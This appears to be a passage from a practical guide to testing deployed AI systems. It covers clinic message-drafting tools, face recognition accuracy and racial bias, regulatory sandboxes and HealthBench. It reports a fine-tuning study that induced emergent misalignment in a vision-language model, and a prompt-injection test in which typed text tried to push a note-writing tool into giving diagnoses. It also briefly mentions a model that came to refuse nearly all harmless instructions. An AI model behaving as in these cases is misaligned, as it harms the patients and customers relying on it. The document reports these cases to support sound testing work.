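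That afternoon, the engineer runs the old and new versions on the 40 held-back prompts. The reviewers score the 80 drafts without knowing which version wrote them. Other clinicians recheck the drafts that failed on the first day and read the new version's replies to 50 ordinary patient messages. The test includes ordinary messages because a small change to the prompt made one model in Nakao and Takemoto's study refuse almost every harmless instruction.

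Suppose the old version fails on ten of the held-back prompts and the new version fails on two, having fixed nine failures and introduced one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is fairly good evidence that the changes helped with prompts like these. Even if the new version had failed on none, the clinics couldn't rule out rarer failures with only 40 prompts. A fix can also work in the laboratory but make no difference in use, as one startup in a regulatory sandbox found with its defence against manipulation.

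Draelos and colleagues point out that nobody can quickly repeat a manual exercise each time a model changes. The clinics can reduce the work by saving all 120 prompts and running them on each new version, much as Chang and colleagues later did with GPT-4o. Clinicians will still have to read the answers, and they should write some new prompts each time, because by then the engineer will have seen the prompts they held back.

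## Tests of face recognition and video surveillance

When the shop integrator's system makes a mistake, it usually harms a customer, who didn't choose the system, can't see its output and may never learn why a guard stopped them. The events that matter are rare, so weeks of ordinary footage may contain almost nothing to test on. Errors also often affect some groups much more than others, which an average error rate hides.

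### What the error rates mean

Suppose a shop compares customers' faces with a watchlist, a set of photos of people it wants to recognise. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of passers-by who aren't on the watchlist but still trigger an alert. Since the software compares each face with every photo, a longer list produces more false alarms:

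false alarm rate ≈ false match rate × number of photos

If a system compares each passer-by with 1,000 photos at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, about one passer-by in 10,000 would trigger a false alarm. For cameras used to detect thefts or fights, false alarms per day are a more sensible measure.

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how often a listed person appears. In a hypothetical shop, the camera sees 10,000 faces a day and one in 10,000 triggers a false alarm. One listed person comes in each week, and the software recognises listed people 90% of the time.

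- False alarms: 7 days × 10,000 faces × 1/10,000 = 7 a week
- Correct alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a week
- Precision: 0.9 / (0.9 + 7) = 11%

A guard who acted on every alert would stop about eight innocent customers for each listed person, even though the software is right about 99.99% of innocent passers-by. Recognising every listed person would raise precision, the share of alerts that are correct, to only 12.5%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 56%.

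*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that University of Essex researchers checked 42 matches from six police trials in London and found that only eight were correct, a precision of 19%. Yet earlier versions of the police software had a false alarm rate of only about 1 in 1,000.

Precision can also be high. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) gives totals of about 2.6 million faces, 350 positive alerts and 4 false ones for 76 deployments by Essex Police, a force east of London, which is a precision of about 99%. Correct alerts were about ten times as frequent per face as in the shop example, and false alarms were about 65 times rarer. These totals can't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

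### What independent tests have found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually evaluates face recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 report on demographic differences that covered nearly 200 algorithms. Idemia was advertising new results from the evaluation in August 2026, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

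An integrator should check which NIST test a vendor is quoting, because some tests compare one photo with another, as a phone does when it unlocks, while a watchlist requires a search through many photos. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says developers' search algorithms need separate tests, even when they're built on one-to-one matching. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of people when the false positive rate is held at 0.3%. At that false positive rate, scanning 10,000 faces a day would produce 30 false alarms, but a shop should get fewer because its watchlist is far shorter than NIST's databases.

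The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has run tests closer to the problem an integrator faces. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes tests in which 405 volunteers, mostly hired extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff during real deployments. The volunteers wore numbered badges, and staff scanned a barcode after each walk, so the researchers knew who had passed and when. The team later replayed the video through NEC's NeoFace software with a watchlist of about 178,000 police photos. They used such a long list to produce enough false alarms to count, then scaled the rate down to lists of realistic size.

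At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised listed volunteers on 89% of their walks. The estimated false alarm rate was 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 photos and 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000. With the shorter list, the shop in the example would get about 1.2 false alarms a week, and about 43% of its alarms would be correct.

The threshold is the similarity score above which the software raises an alert. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) showed its effect most clearly when it replayed the same video through Corsight Apollo 4, the product that Essex Police uses. The table gives results from NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), with a watchlist of 180,000.

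| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alarms, white | False alarms, Asian | False alarms, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% |
| 40 | 95.4% | 0.30% | 3.27% | 6.98% |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 found about six more people in every hundred, but multiplied false alarms by 17. At 40, Black women triggered a false alarm on 10.2% of walks and white women on 0.2%. With 1,800 photos instead of 180,000, all the false alarm rates should be about a hundredth as high, but the gap between groups would remain. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns users and vendors against raising the recognition rate so high that they can't manage the false alarms.

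NPL calls the Corsight software equitable at a setting of 55 because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Only three volunteers triggered false alarms at that setting, so this is weak reassurance. In the NEC test, with the revised camera settings, seven volunteers triggered false alarms at 0.6, and none of them was white. White people made up about 45% of the walks, so if the risk were equal, the chance that all seven would be non-white is about 1.5%. This comparison was chosen after seeing the data, but I would not treat the groups as equal on this evidence.

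Differences in accuracy between demographic groups also vary between products, so an integrator can't assume that a finding about bias in one product applies to another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec software that British police use to search a national photo database. At a threshold of 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found only 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black people. Corsight, by contrast, was best at recognising Black men.

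### Why a published result may not hold in one shop

Essex Police also commissioned a field test from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past the force's camera vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that at a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. NPL had measured 89% for Corsight at the same threshold.

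Nobody has fully explained the gap, but NPL's set-up probably made the software's task easier. Its watchlist used high-quality portraits of the volunteers taken on the day of the walk, and NPL told them not to look down at their phones. A shop's watchlist might consist of old, blurred stills from its own cameras. Mansfield notes that poor watchlist photos had tended to increase false alarms in earlier deployments.

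Camera position and crowding also affect recognition. On the busiest day of the NEC test, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of walks and taller people on 91%, probably because others blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff, extreme heat disabled the cameras, and recognition was worse with the hastily installed replacement until the team adjusted the settings.

The Cambridge test also found that false alarms were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, while only one in four of the actors was Black. The researchers said this was unlikely to be chance alone, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. If everyone had the same risk of being misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless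 says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The force paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and resumed them in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55.

Thresholds don't transfer between products either. Campaigners pointed out that Essex Police had earlier promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from NPL's test of NEC's software, which the force doesn't use. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem, because it can change the scores the software gives the same pair of faces. NPL's results apply to the version it tested, so an integrator that fine-tunes the model has to choose and test a new threshold.

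### The French experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

Many surveillance systems look for events without identifying anyone. France tested this kind of software under a 2023 law, passed for the Paris Olympics, that excluded face recognition. The software analysed live video from venues and public transport and alerted an operator, who decided what to do. A decree limited it to eight types of event, which the French Senate lists in a summary of the experiment. An evaluation committee then judged how well the software had detected these events.

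| Type of event | Committee's finding |
|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden area, movement against the normal direction, overcrowding | Satisfactory overall |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, needs improvement |
| Abandoned objects, firearms | Uneven |
| Fires, people on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

The software did best on events that operators can define fairly simply, such as someone crossing a line on the screen. Theft is probably harder to detect, because putting a phone in a pocket can look the same as stealing one. Performance also depended on calibration and repeated adjustments with the supplier, so an integrator should budget for calibration at each site and retest afterwards. Operators couldn't see what had triggered an alert.

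According to a later Sénat report, the experiment didn't allow a real evaluation. Its authorisation expired in March 2025, and the Constitutional Council struck down a first attempt to extend it. Parliament returned to the experiment in a bill for the 2030 Winter Games, discussed in a report by the Assemblée nationale. Deputies have also examined a bill on algorithmic video in shops, which the Assemblée nationale rapporteur proposed rewriting to include the Olympic law's safeguards. An integrator should check which provisions are in force before running even a trial in France.

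### A vision-language model trained on faces

The integrator's model handles both images and text, so fine-tuning might also cause emergent misalignment. Gulati and Raval tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a safety-trained model from Google, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 1,500 examples, each pairing a photo of a face with a question and a racist answer, such as a claim that a teenager must belong to a gang. They then asked the model questions on 250 unrelated everyday pictures. A judge model scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst score.

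| Model | Score, questions with pictures | Score, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, LoRA rank 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned, LoRA rank 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

The starting model scored 1.4 on the questions with pictures. A larger add-on did more damage, but raising the rank to 256 added less than a point. At rank 8, the size that Borodin and colleagues used for shop cameras, a text-only test would have missed almost all of the problem, so the integrator should test with pictures.

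Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. This score and its margin of error are identical to those for rank 8, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake. The effect of a small share of harmful data is therefore uncertain.

Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject reduced the rank-128 score from 70.7 to 40.8. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered reduced the score only to 50.4. The harmless examples removed less than half of the damage, whereas training on correct answers almost completely reversed emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4o. The two teams used different models, data and scoring, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

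The experiment used deliberately racist data and no surveillance footage, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning on ordinary theft clips would affect a model. A more realistic danger is fine-tuning on an archive of incident notes in which guards describe some customers as suspicious because of how they look. There is very little direct evidence on fine-tuned models in surveillance. NPL tested vendors' standard products, and Borodin and colleagues studied how to detect events on shop cameras. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a model on ordinary shop footage and compare its false alarms between groups before and after.

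### Companies that lacked test evidence

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, had put poor-quality photos on its watchlist and hadn't monitored false alarms. According to the FTC, staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, and false alarms were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

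A year later the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a company that sold face recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias and trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company lacked evidence for its claims about bias and had used images of only about 100,000 people. The settlement prohibits such claims unless the company has competent and reliable testing to support them. An integrator should ask for a vendor's test report before copying the vendor's claim onto its own website.

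### A test that one shop can run

The integrator can build a local test around staged events and a shadow period, in which the system runs on real customers but guards don't see its alerts. It might recruit 40 volunteers, ten from each of four groups chosen to reflect the shop's customers and any weaknesses in published tests. Each volunteer would stage five thefts and do five harmless things that could look like theft, such as putting their own phone in a pocket or returning an item to the shelf. Half of the scenes should take place when the shop is busy, with the staff warned in advance.

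If the system detects 160 of the 200 thefts, the detection rate is 80%. Each person commits five of the thefts, and if results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 thefts provide about as much evidence as 111 independent ones. The 95% interval then runs from about 73% to 87%. Comparisons between groups are much less precise because each group has only ten people, and the test would reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. It can therefore reveal a system that fails badly on one group, but finding no difference wouldn't show that the system treats all groups equally.

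Tests with volunteers alone can't measure rare false matches. If 400 walks produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 0.75%, or 75 false alarms a day in a shop that scans 10,000 faces daily. The integrator can copy Mansfield's method and add thousands of licensed photos of strangers to the test watchlist, then scale the result down. It should also keep the volunteers' video, with their consent. NPL used its 2022 recordings to test a different product about three years later, and the integrator could replay its own after each round of fine-tuning.

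The shadow period shows how often ordinary customers trigger false alarms. Suppose the owner will accept at most one a day, or 14 in two weeks. The integrator and the owner agree on these rules before they start:

- **7 or fewer false alarms:** the system passes. If the true rate were one a day, so few would occur only about 3% of the time.
- **8 to 20:** they run one more two-week period and make no changes to the system.
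- **21 or more:** they stop and fix the system, then start again. A system with exactly one false alarm a day would fail this way about 5% of the time.

These percentages are valid only if the alarms are independent, so the integrator should check whether one regular customer caused several. Someone also has to decide whether each alert was correct. For a suspected theft, a reviewer can watch the clip, but a face match is harder to verify. Mansfield ignored matches between the public and the police photos because nobody could establish which were correct.

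The owner should also stop the system if tests with the volunteers reveal a serious failure for one group, or if someone moves a camera or changes the threshold without a retest. Paying the volunteers might cost $1,600, assuming two hours each at $20 an hour. Reviewing a few alerts a day adds little work, but the integrator will need several days to prepare the scenes and analyse the results.

Face recognition still scans every customer during a shadow period, so the legal limits on biometric identification apply even if no guard acts on an alert. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* raises a related doubt about whether ten London police trials were only trials, since they looked for people the police actually wanted. If the shop can't lawfully scan its customers, it will have to test the system on volunteers.

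### The objection to accurate surveillance

A system could pass all of these tests and still be wrong to use. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, argues that general mass surveillance with face recognition has no place in a democracy. On this view, scanning millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything is part of the harm, however accurate the system is. Better accuracy may even make people want to use the system in more places.

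Correct alerts can also be unfair. In the Cambridge test, the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that Black offenders therefore face a greater chance of being identified. Reducing false alarms wouldn't remove this difference in recognition rates.

Essex Police replies that face recognition can be less intrusive than other ways of finding people, and that it has led to more than 120 arrests and helped to find missing people at risk. Policing Insight adds that human observers make far more mistakes at similar tasks. That is a good answer to someone who would trust a guard's memory over the software, but it doesn't address Big Brother Watch's main objection, because no guard could compare 10,000 faces a day with a list of photos.

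The French rapporteur on the shops bill believes safeguards can reconcile preventing theft with privacy. Whether the intrusion is justified depends partly on how much theft the system prevents, which an accuracy test doesn't measure. Big Brother Watch says the Cambridge research found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments in Essex. Before scanning every customer's face, a shop owner should have some evidence that this will prevent more theft than a less intrusive measure, such as moving expensive goods closer to the till.

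## What regulatory sandboxes have found

The clinics and the shop integrator have so far planned their tests without outside help. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with a firm for a limited time while the firm tests a new product. The UK's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016 for firms whose digital products didn't fit the existing rules. Health care and AI regulators have since adopted the idea.

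### From application to exit

The AI Airlock is the UK's sandbox for AI medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, began it with a one-year pilot in April 2024 and followed this with a second phase in April 2025. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes these steps:

1. A firm applies with a product and a question about how the rules apply to it. In phase 2, firms had three weeks to do this.
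2. MHRA staff check that the product is eligible and interview a shortlist. A board of clinicians, officials, academics and industry representatives approves the final group.
3. The firm and MHRA look for gaps in the rules and write a test plan together.
4. The firm tests the product. It may discuss scenarios with experts at a workshop, run the product on data away from any clinic, or run it in a real setting without affecting anyone's care.
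5. The firm analyses its results and writes a case report. MHRA uses the reports to recommend changes to guidance and regulation.

The pilot drew about 40 applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). MHRA shortlisted nine firms and chose five. One became insolvent and the other four finished. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) counts 36 applications, but MHRA's breakdown by type of organisation adds up to 39. Phase 2 took 7 of 51 applicants.

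Finishing the Airlock doesn't count as approval, and firms must still comply with medical device law before they sell anything. The pilot aimed to find problems with the rules rather than to certify products, so MHRA staff didn't examine the firms' technical files or test data.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the EU's sandboxes can't relax legal rules during testing, and that a firm that completes one gets no presumption that its system complies with the Act. Article 57 protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. Participants receive an exit report, which regulators and outside assessors must take into account in the firm's favour.

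### A note-writing tool in real consultations

The startup TORTUS AI makes a tool that transcribes consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical note, which the clinician must review. The company presents the tool as a documentation aid and has self-certified it in the lowest British device class. However, if the model adds something nobody said, the note could influence a diagnosis or prescription, which goes beyond the tool's intended purpose. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of participants' own accounts, TORTUS AI describes how it tested for this.

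The company tested two protections that it already used. The Shell compares the note with the transcript and with anything the clinician typed in, then removes or corrects whatever these don't support. The Context Guardrail screens the clinician's typed text for instructions that the tool shouldn't follow, such as a request for a diagnosis. The test had five steps:

1. The company took simulated consultations, mostly from public datasets, and added typed text meant to change the tool's behaviour. One example asked for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan.
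2. It generated notes with both protections off, with each one on alone, and with both on.
3. It did the same with real consultations in shadow mode. A separate program reran the text under each setting without storing it or changing the note that the clinician used.
4. Software split each note into short chunks and calculated precision, the share of chunks that the transcript or typed text supported.
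5. A judge model, GPT-5.2, decided whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A single such chunk was enough for the note to count as having out-of-scope content.

The main analysis covered 100 simulated consultations. For real ones, it covered 580 consultations for out-of-scope content and 1,745 for precision.

| Protections on | Out-of-scope content, simulated notes | Out-of-scope content, real notes | Precision, simulated | Precision, real |
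|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| Context Guardrail | 42% | 30% | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| Shell | 13% | 17% | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 0.998 | 0.989 |

The Shell clearly helped in both settings. Even with both protections on, though, one in five real notes had out-of-scope content. Precision was 0.989, but each note has many chunks, and any of them can contain an error. The simulated test also made the protected tool look better than it was, with 0.2% of chunks unsupported, compared with about 1.1% in real notes.

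The Context Guardrail reduced out-of-scope content in the simulated consultations but had no significant effect in real ones. TORTUS AI says this is because real users rarely try to manipulate the tool, and only 15% of real consultations included any typed text. The table's figure of 30%, an apparent fall from 39%, is probably a misprint. A yes-or-no measure with a rate of 30% has a standard deviation of 0.46, but the company gives 0.49, which would fit a rate of about 40%. The average share of affected chunks also barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. The guardrail may still be worth keeping in case someone attacks the tool, but consultations without attacks can't show whether it would work.

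The judge model flagged 39% of notes for invented statements that might matter, though these were not necessarily diagnoses. In one simulated note, it flagged advice to seek help if symptoms got worse that nobody had given. In another, it flagged a statement that the patient had never been near asbestos at work, which could lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease. A clinician might have judged some of the statements differently. TORTUS AI had hoped to have clinicians label notes with a checklist, but it used the judge model partly because time was short.

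The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but TORTUS AI ran all the tests and analysed the results. The company had a commercial interest in showing that its protections work, and because it doesn't store the consultations, nobody else can easily check the figures. In the French video surveillance experiment, by contrast, a separate committee judged the software. TORTUS AI also dropped its plan to measure omissions, to keep the analysis manageable. Precision measures only how much of what is in the note is correct, so a note that left out a patient's chest pain could still score 1.

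The clinics could easily copy this design by running the same past messages through their model with each protection on and off, and having clinicians read a sample of the flagged statements. If they have nothing like the Shell, the 39% is probably a better guide for them than the 20%, although their model drafts replies rather than consultation notes.

### Updating NHS England's summary tool

NHS England used the Airlock to study how to update a model safely. Its Safe Summarisation tool drafts a summary of a hospital stay from the notes, for a clinician to check. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, so the team has to adapt when Anthropic retires or replaces a model. The team wrote a plan for such changes, similar to the ones the FDA authorises, and tested it using only synthetic notes.

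In the first test, the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a judge model to score the summaries from both versions and compared the scores with a statistical test. The newer model's summaries were more complete and concise but less readable. Team members who read some of the summaries found that the newer model tended to pack in more information.

Small changes to the prompt also had measurable effects. Telling the model it was a senior consultant made its summaries more complete, and telling it it was an administrative assistant without medical training made them more readable.

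The team also ran the same notes through the whole process 500 times to see how much the scores varied by chance. The groundedness score, which measures whether the notes support the summary, stayed at its maximum. The completeness score varied widely, and the team hadn't calibrated the judge model against human judgments. The team concluded that its completeness measure probably wasn't good enough, which also casts some doubt on the gains in the first two tests.

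A second measure of completeness relies more on clinical judgement. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the meanings of the two answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is 0. The clinics could write a similar list for their drafts to catch the kind of omission that TORTUS AI's precision score misses. One question could be whether the reply tells the patient what to do if symptoms get worse.

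The most worrying result came from a test of drift, in which the scores didn't change when the team added an invented disease to the second half of four weeks of notes. The summarising model could infer enough about the disease from the surrounding text, and the judge model had no more information about it than the summarising model did. The completeness score fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other details, leaving little more than the disease's name. A judge model may therefore miss a change that the model it scores also fails to detect. The team suggests watching for unusual inputs and getting quick feedback from users.

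The team planned to test whether clinicians come to rely too much on the summaries, but lacked the time and regular users to do so. NHS England describes the change plan as plausible but unproven in live conditions. The plan also faces a legal obstacle, because draft rules that the UK government published in 2026 recognise such plans only for devices that need an outside assessor, and NHS England intends to certify its tool itself in the lowest class.

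### Answers from clinical guidelines

In the pilot, the firm AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions by retrieving passages from British clinical guidelines. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which, and people checked all 872 answers.

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations (false or unsupported claims) in 436 answers, while ChatGPT-4o produced them in 23 of 436 (5.3%). By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate could be as high as 0.7%. SmartGuideline failed to answer five questions, and ChatGPT-4o failed to answer three. An earlier version of SmartGuideline also produced no hallucinations, but it left 35 of 413 questions (8.5%) unanswered because, under its strict safety rules, it handled unfamiliar wording poorly.

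Retrieval did better here than in most of the studies of medical exam questions, probably because AutoMedica took its questions from the same guidance that SmartGuideline searches. AutoMedica didn't compare its system with ordinary retrieval, so the test doesn't show whether its method is better.

AutoMedica treated unanswered questions as carrying no clinical risk because they gave the doctor no information to act on. This seems to understate the risk. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria", which might lead a busy doctor to conclude that there are none.

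### The other Airlock cases

The other eight cases produced fewer figures that a small deployer can use. Four of them (Numan, Octopath, Eye2Gene and DeepX) took part only in workshops. The table draws on the case reports and the conclusions of the MHRA and its experts.

| Participant and product | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Philips, summaries of radiology reports | A judge model gave higher marks to summaries with recommendations, even ones that radiologists thought inappropriate |
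| OncoFlow, support for cancer treatment meetings | Regulators, clinicians and patients need different explanations of the same output |
| Newton's Tree, monitoring of hospital AI | A review of 180 reports at two hospitals found signs of over-reliance on the AI at one |
| Numan, a weight-loss coaching chatbot | General diet advice seemed acceptable for a wellbeing product, but interpreting a person's blood tests brought it closer to being a medical device |
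| Panakeia, analysis of bowel cancer slides | An update improved accuracy without changing the product's purpose, but guidance didn't clearly say whether it counted as a significant change |
| Octopath, counts of dividing cells in tumours | The software reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, so their counts may be a poor standard to judge it by |
| Eye2Gene, diagnosis of inherited eye disease | Genetic tests are inconclusive in over 40% of cases, so monitoring often can't tell whether the software was right |
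| DeepX, triage of skin lesions | Good average accuracy can hide poor results on some skin tones, and UK data for correcting them is scarce |

Numan's case is the most relevant to the clinics. The new features of its chatbot might each be low-risk, but together they could turn it from a wellbeing product into a medical device. The workshop participants doubted that a disclaimer would prevent this. If the clinics add patients' test results to their drafting tool and later let it retain past conversations, they should review the whole system, not only the latest addition.

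### Sandboxes in the EU

Every EU member state must set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in another country's. The EU has moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Spain was the first to start a sandbox. It opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, used this experience to write guides to complying with the AI Act, published in December 2025. The guides will probably help more small firms than the sandbox, because firms can use them without being admitted to it. They predate the July 2026 amendments, so readers should check the deadlines and the simplified requirements against the current law.

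Marcelin also cites Ahern's August 2025 count. Spain had the only working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. These numbers add up to 26 of the 27 member states, and more sandboxes may have opened since.

Under the Act, national authorities must give small and medium-sized EU firms and startups priority access to sandboxes, normally free of charge. Authorities must also try to keep up with demand, though they may not have enough staff. The integrator's face-recognition system would be a good candidate, since sandboxes are mainly for firms preparing high-risk systems for the market.

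The European Commission has proposed an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises directly, which are mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Small deployers that fine-tune someone else's model would therefore usually have to apply to a national sandbox.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Most of the Airlock's tests kept the AI's output away from patients, but Utah is allowing an AI to treat them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

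Doctors' supervision of Nolla's AI becomes lighter as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What a doctor checks | Highest error rate still plausible if the doctor finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | The AI's decisions, afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | A sample each week | Depends on the size of the sample |

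The last column uses the rule of three and assumes that the doctor reviews every case up to the 500th and recognises every error. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for an acne cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner. The short list of treatments is therefore as important to safety as the checks. Weekly samples also build up evidence slowly. A doctor who checked 20 prescriptions a week would need 15 weeks to review 300.

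The clinics could use a similar scheme if they wanted to send some replies without a clinician reading them first. They might begin with messages about appointments and return to full checking after any dangerous reply. They should also set a maximum number of errors for each stage, because reaching the 500th patient doesn't by itself show that the system is safe.

### Are sandboxes worth the effort?

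Participants generally think sandboxes are useful. Firms in the Airlock's pilot told independent evaluators from the University of Nottingham that the sandbox gave them a reason to do safety testing they would have needed to do anyway. Dom Pimenta, the chief executive of TORTUS AI, told the MHRA that learning about regulators' aims had been particularly valuable. These views come from firms that won places, and they don't show that the firms' products harm fewer patients. Ahern notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work, though studies of financial technology have linked them to more investment.

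Ahern argues that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a small number of firms, and that advice centres may help far more firms sooner. The British government has given the Airlock £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. If it took seven firms a year, as in phase 2, that would be about £170,000 per firm. MHRA says the longer funding will allow more ambitious tests that don't have to fit into a single financial year. It also publishes its findings, so firms without a place can learn from them.

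The firms admitted to the Airlock may not be typical. Over three-quarters of the pilot's applicants had 50 employees or fewer, but a firm that wanted to run virtual or real-world tests needed its own data, a test environment and a product ready for testing. The Nottingham evaluation found that the chosen firms were already well prepared for their regulatory problem, which MHRA says was necessary because of the short timetable. Most firms in the Airlock therefore had more testing expertise than a clinic with one engineer, so its results may be too optimistic for small deployers.

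Supervision could also vary between countries. Marcelin warns that some EU authorities may have more resources than others, and that firms might deliberately choose a less strict sandbox. The Commission has responded with common rules, published in draft in December 2025, and closer coordination between national sandboxes. The UK has only one Airlock, but the MHRA left the testing to the participants. That is reasonable when the aim is to find gaps in the rules, but it would be a serious weakness if customers took a place in the Airlock as proof that a product was safe.

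Participants in phase 2 complained most consistently that the findings hadn't led to clear guidance. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated that phase, recommended making such guidance a priority. The pilot had already produced 40 recommendations, including guidance on hallucinations and on monitoring products after launch. MHRA says it is working on the problem and will focus on it in the next phase. It has also passed its findings to a national commission on regulating AI in health care. The draft rules on change plans show that regulation can change, but they don't help makers of lowest-class devices, such as TORTUS AI.

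A small deployer should therefore apply if its main difficulty is working out how the rules treat its product. The clinics, for example, might want to know when a drafting tool becomes a medical device. But the pilot accepted only firms that intended their product to be a medical device, so the clinics couldn't have joined with a tool they meant to keep outside device law. If the clinics mainly need test cases and people to review the answers, the Airlock is unlikely to provide them.

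## Shared testbeds and pooled evaluation

The clinics can also share the work of testing with other organisations. They can run a public benchmark, pay a specialist firm to test their product, or join a network in which each hospital keeps its data and runs the same test on its own machines. Each option costs less than building everything alone. But shared tests may not reflect the messages the clinics' own patients send, and no other organisation has the clinics' fine-tuned model.

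### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 medical conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. For each conversation, doctors listed things that a good or bad reply might contain and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. A judge model then decides which of them a reply contains. Shi and colleagues, who used HealthBench to measure medical quality, give the formula:

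score = points earned, minus deductions / total of the positive points

Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the doctors' list looks like this invented one:

| What the reply does | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take ibuprofen | +10 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 |
| Asks about recent bleeding | +4 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −8 |

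A draft that only tells the patient not to take ibuprofen earns 10 of the 20 positive points, or 50%. A draft that only recommends a dose scores −8 out of 20, or −40%. The benchmark averages the scores for all conversations and replaces a negative average with zero.

The short draft would be a reasonable start for a clinician who will edit it, yet it gets only half marks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark suite from Stanford and Microsoft, similarly argues that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious answers from a model that works alone, which suits a test of a public chatbot better than a test of a clinician's assistant. The doctors' lists also miss many kinds of bad advice, as Draelos and colleagues objected.

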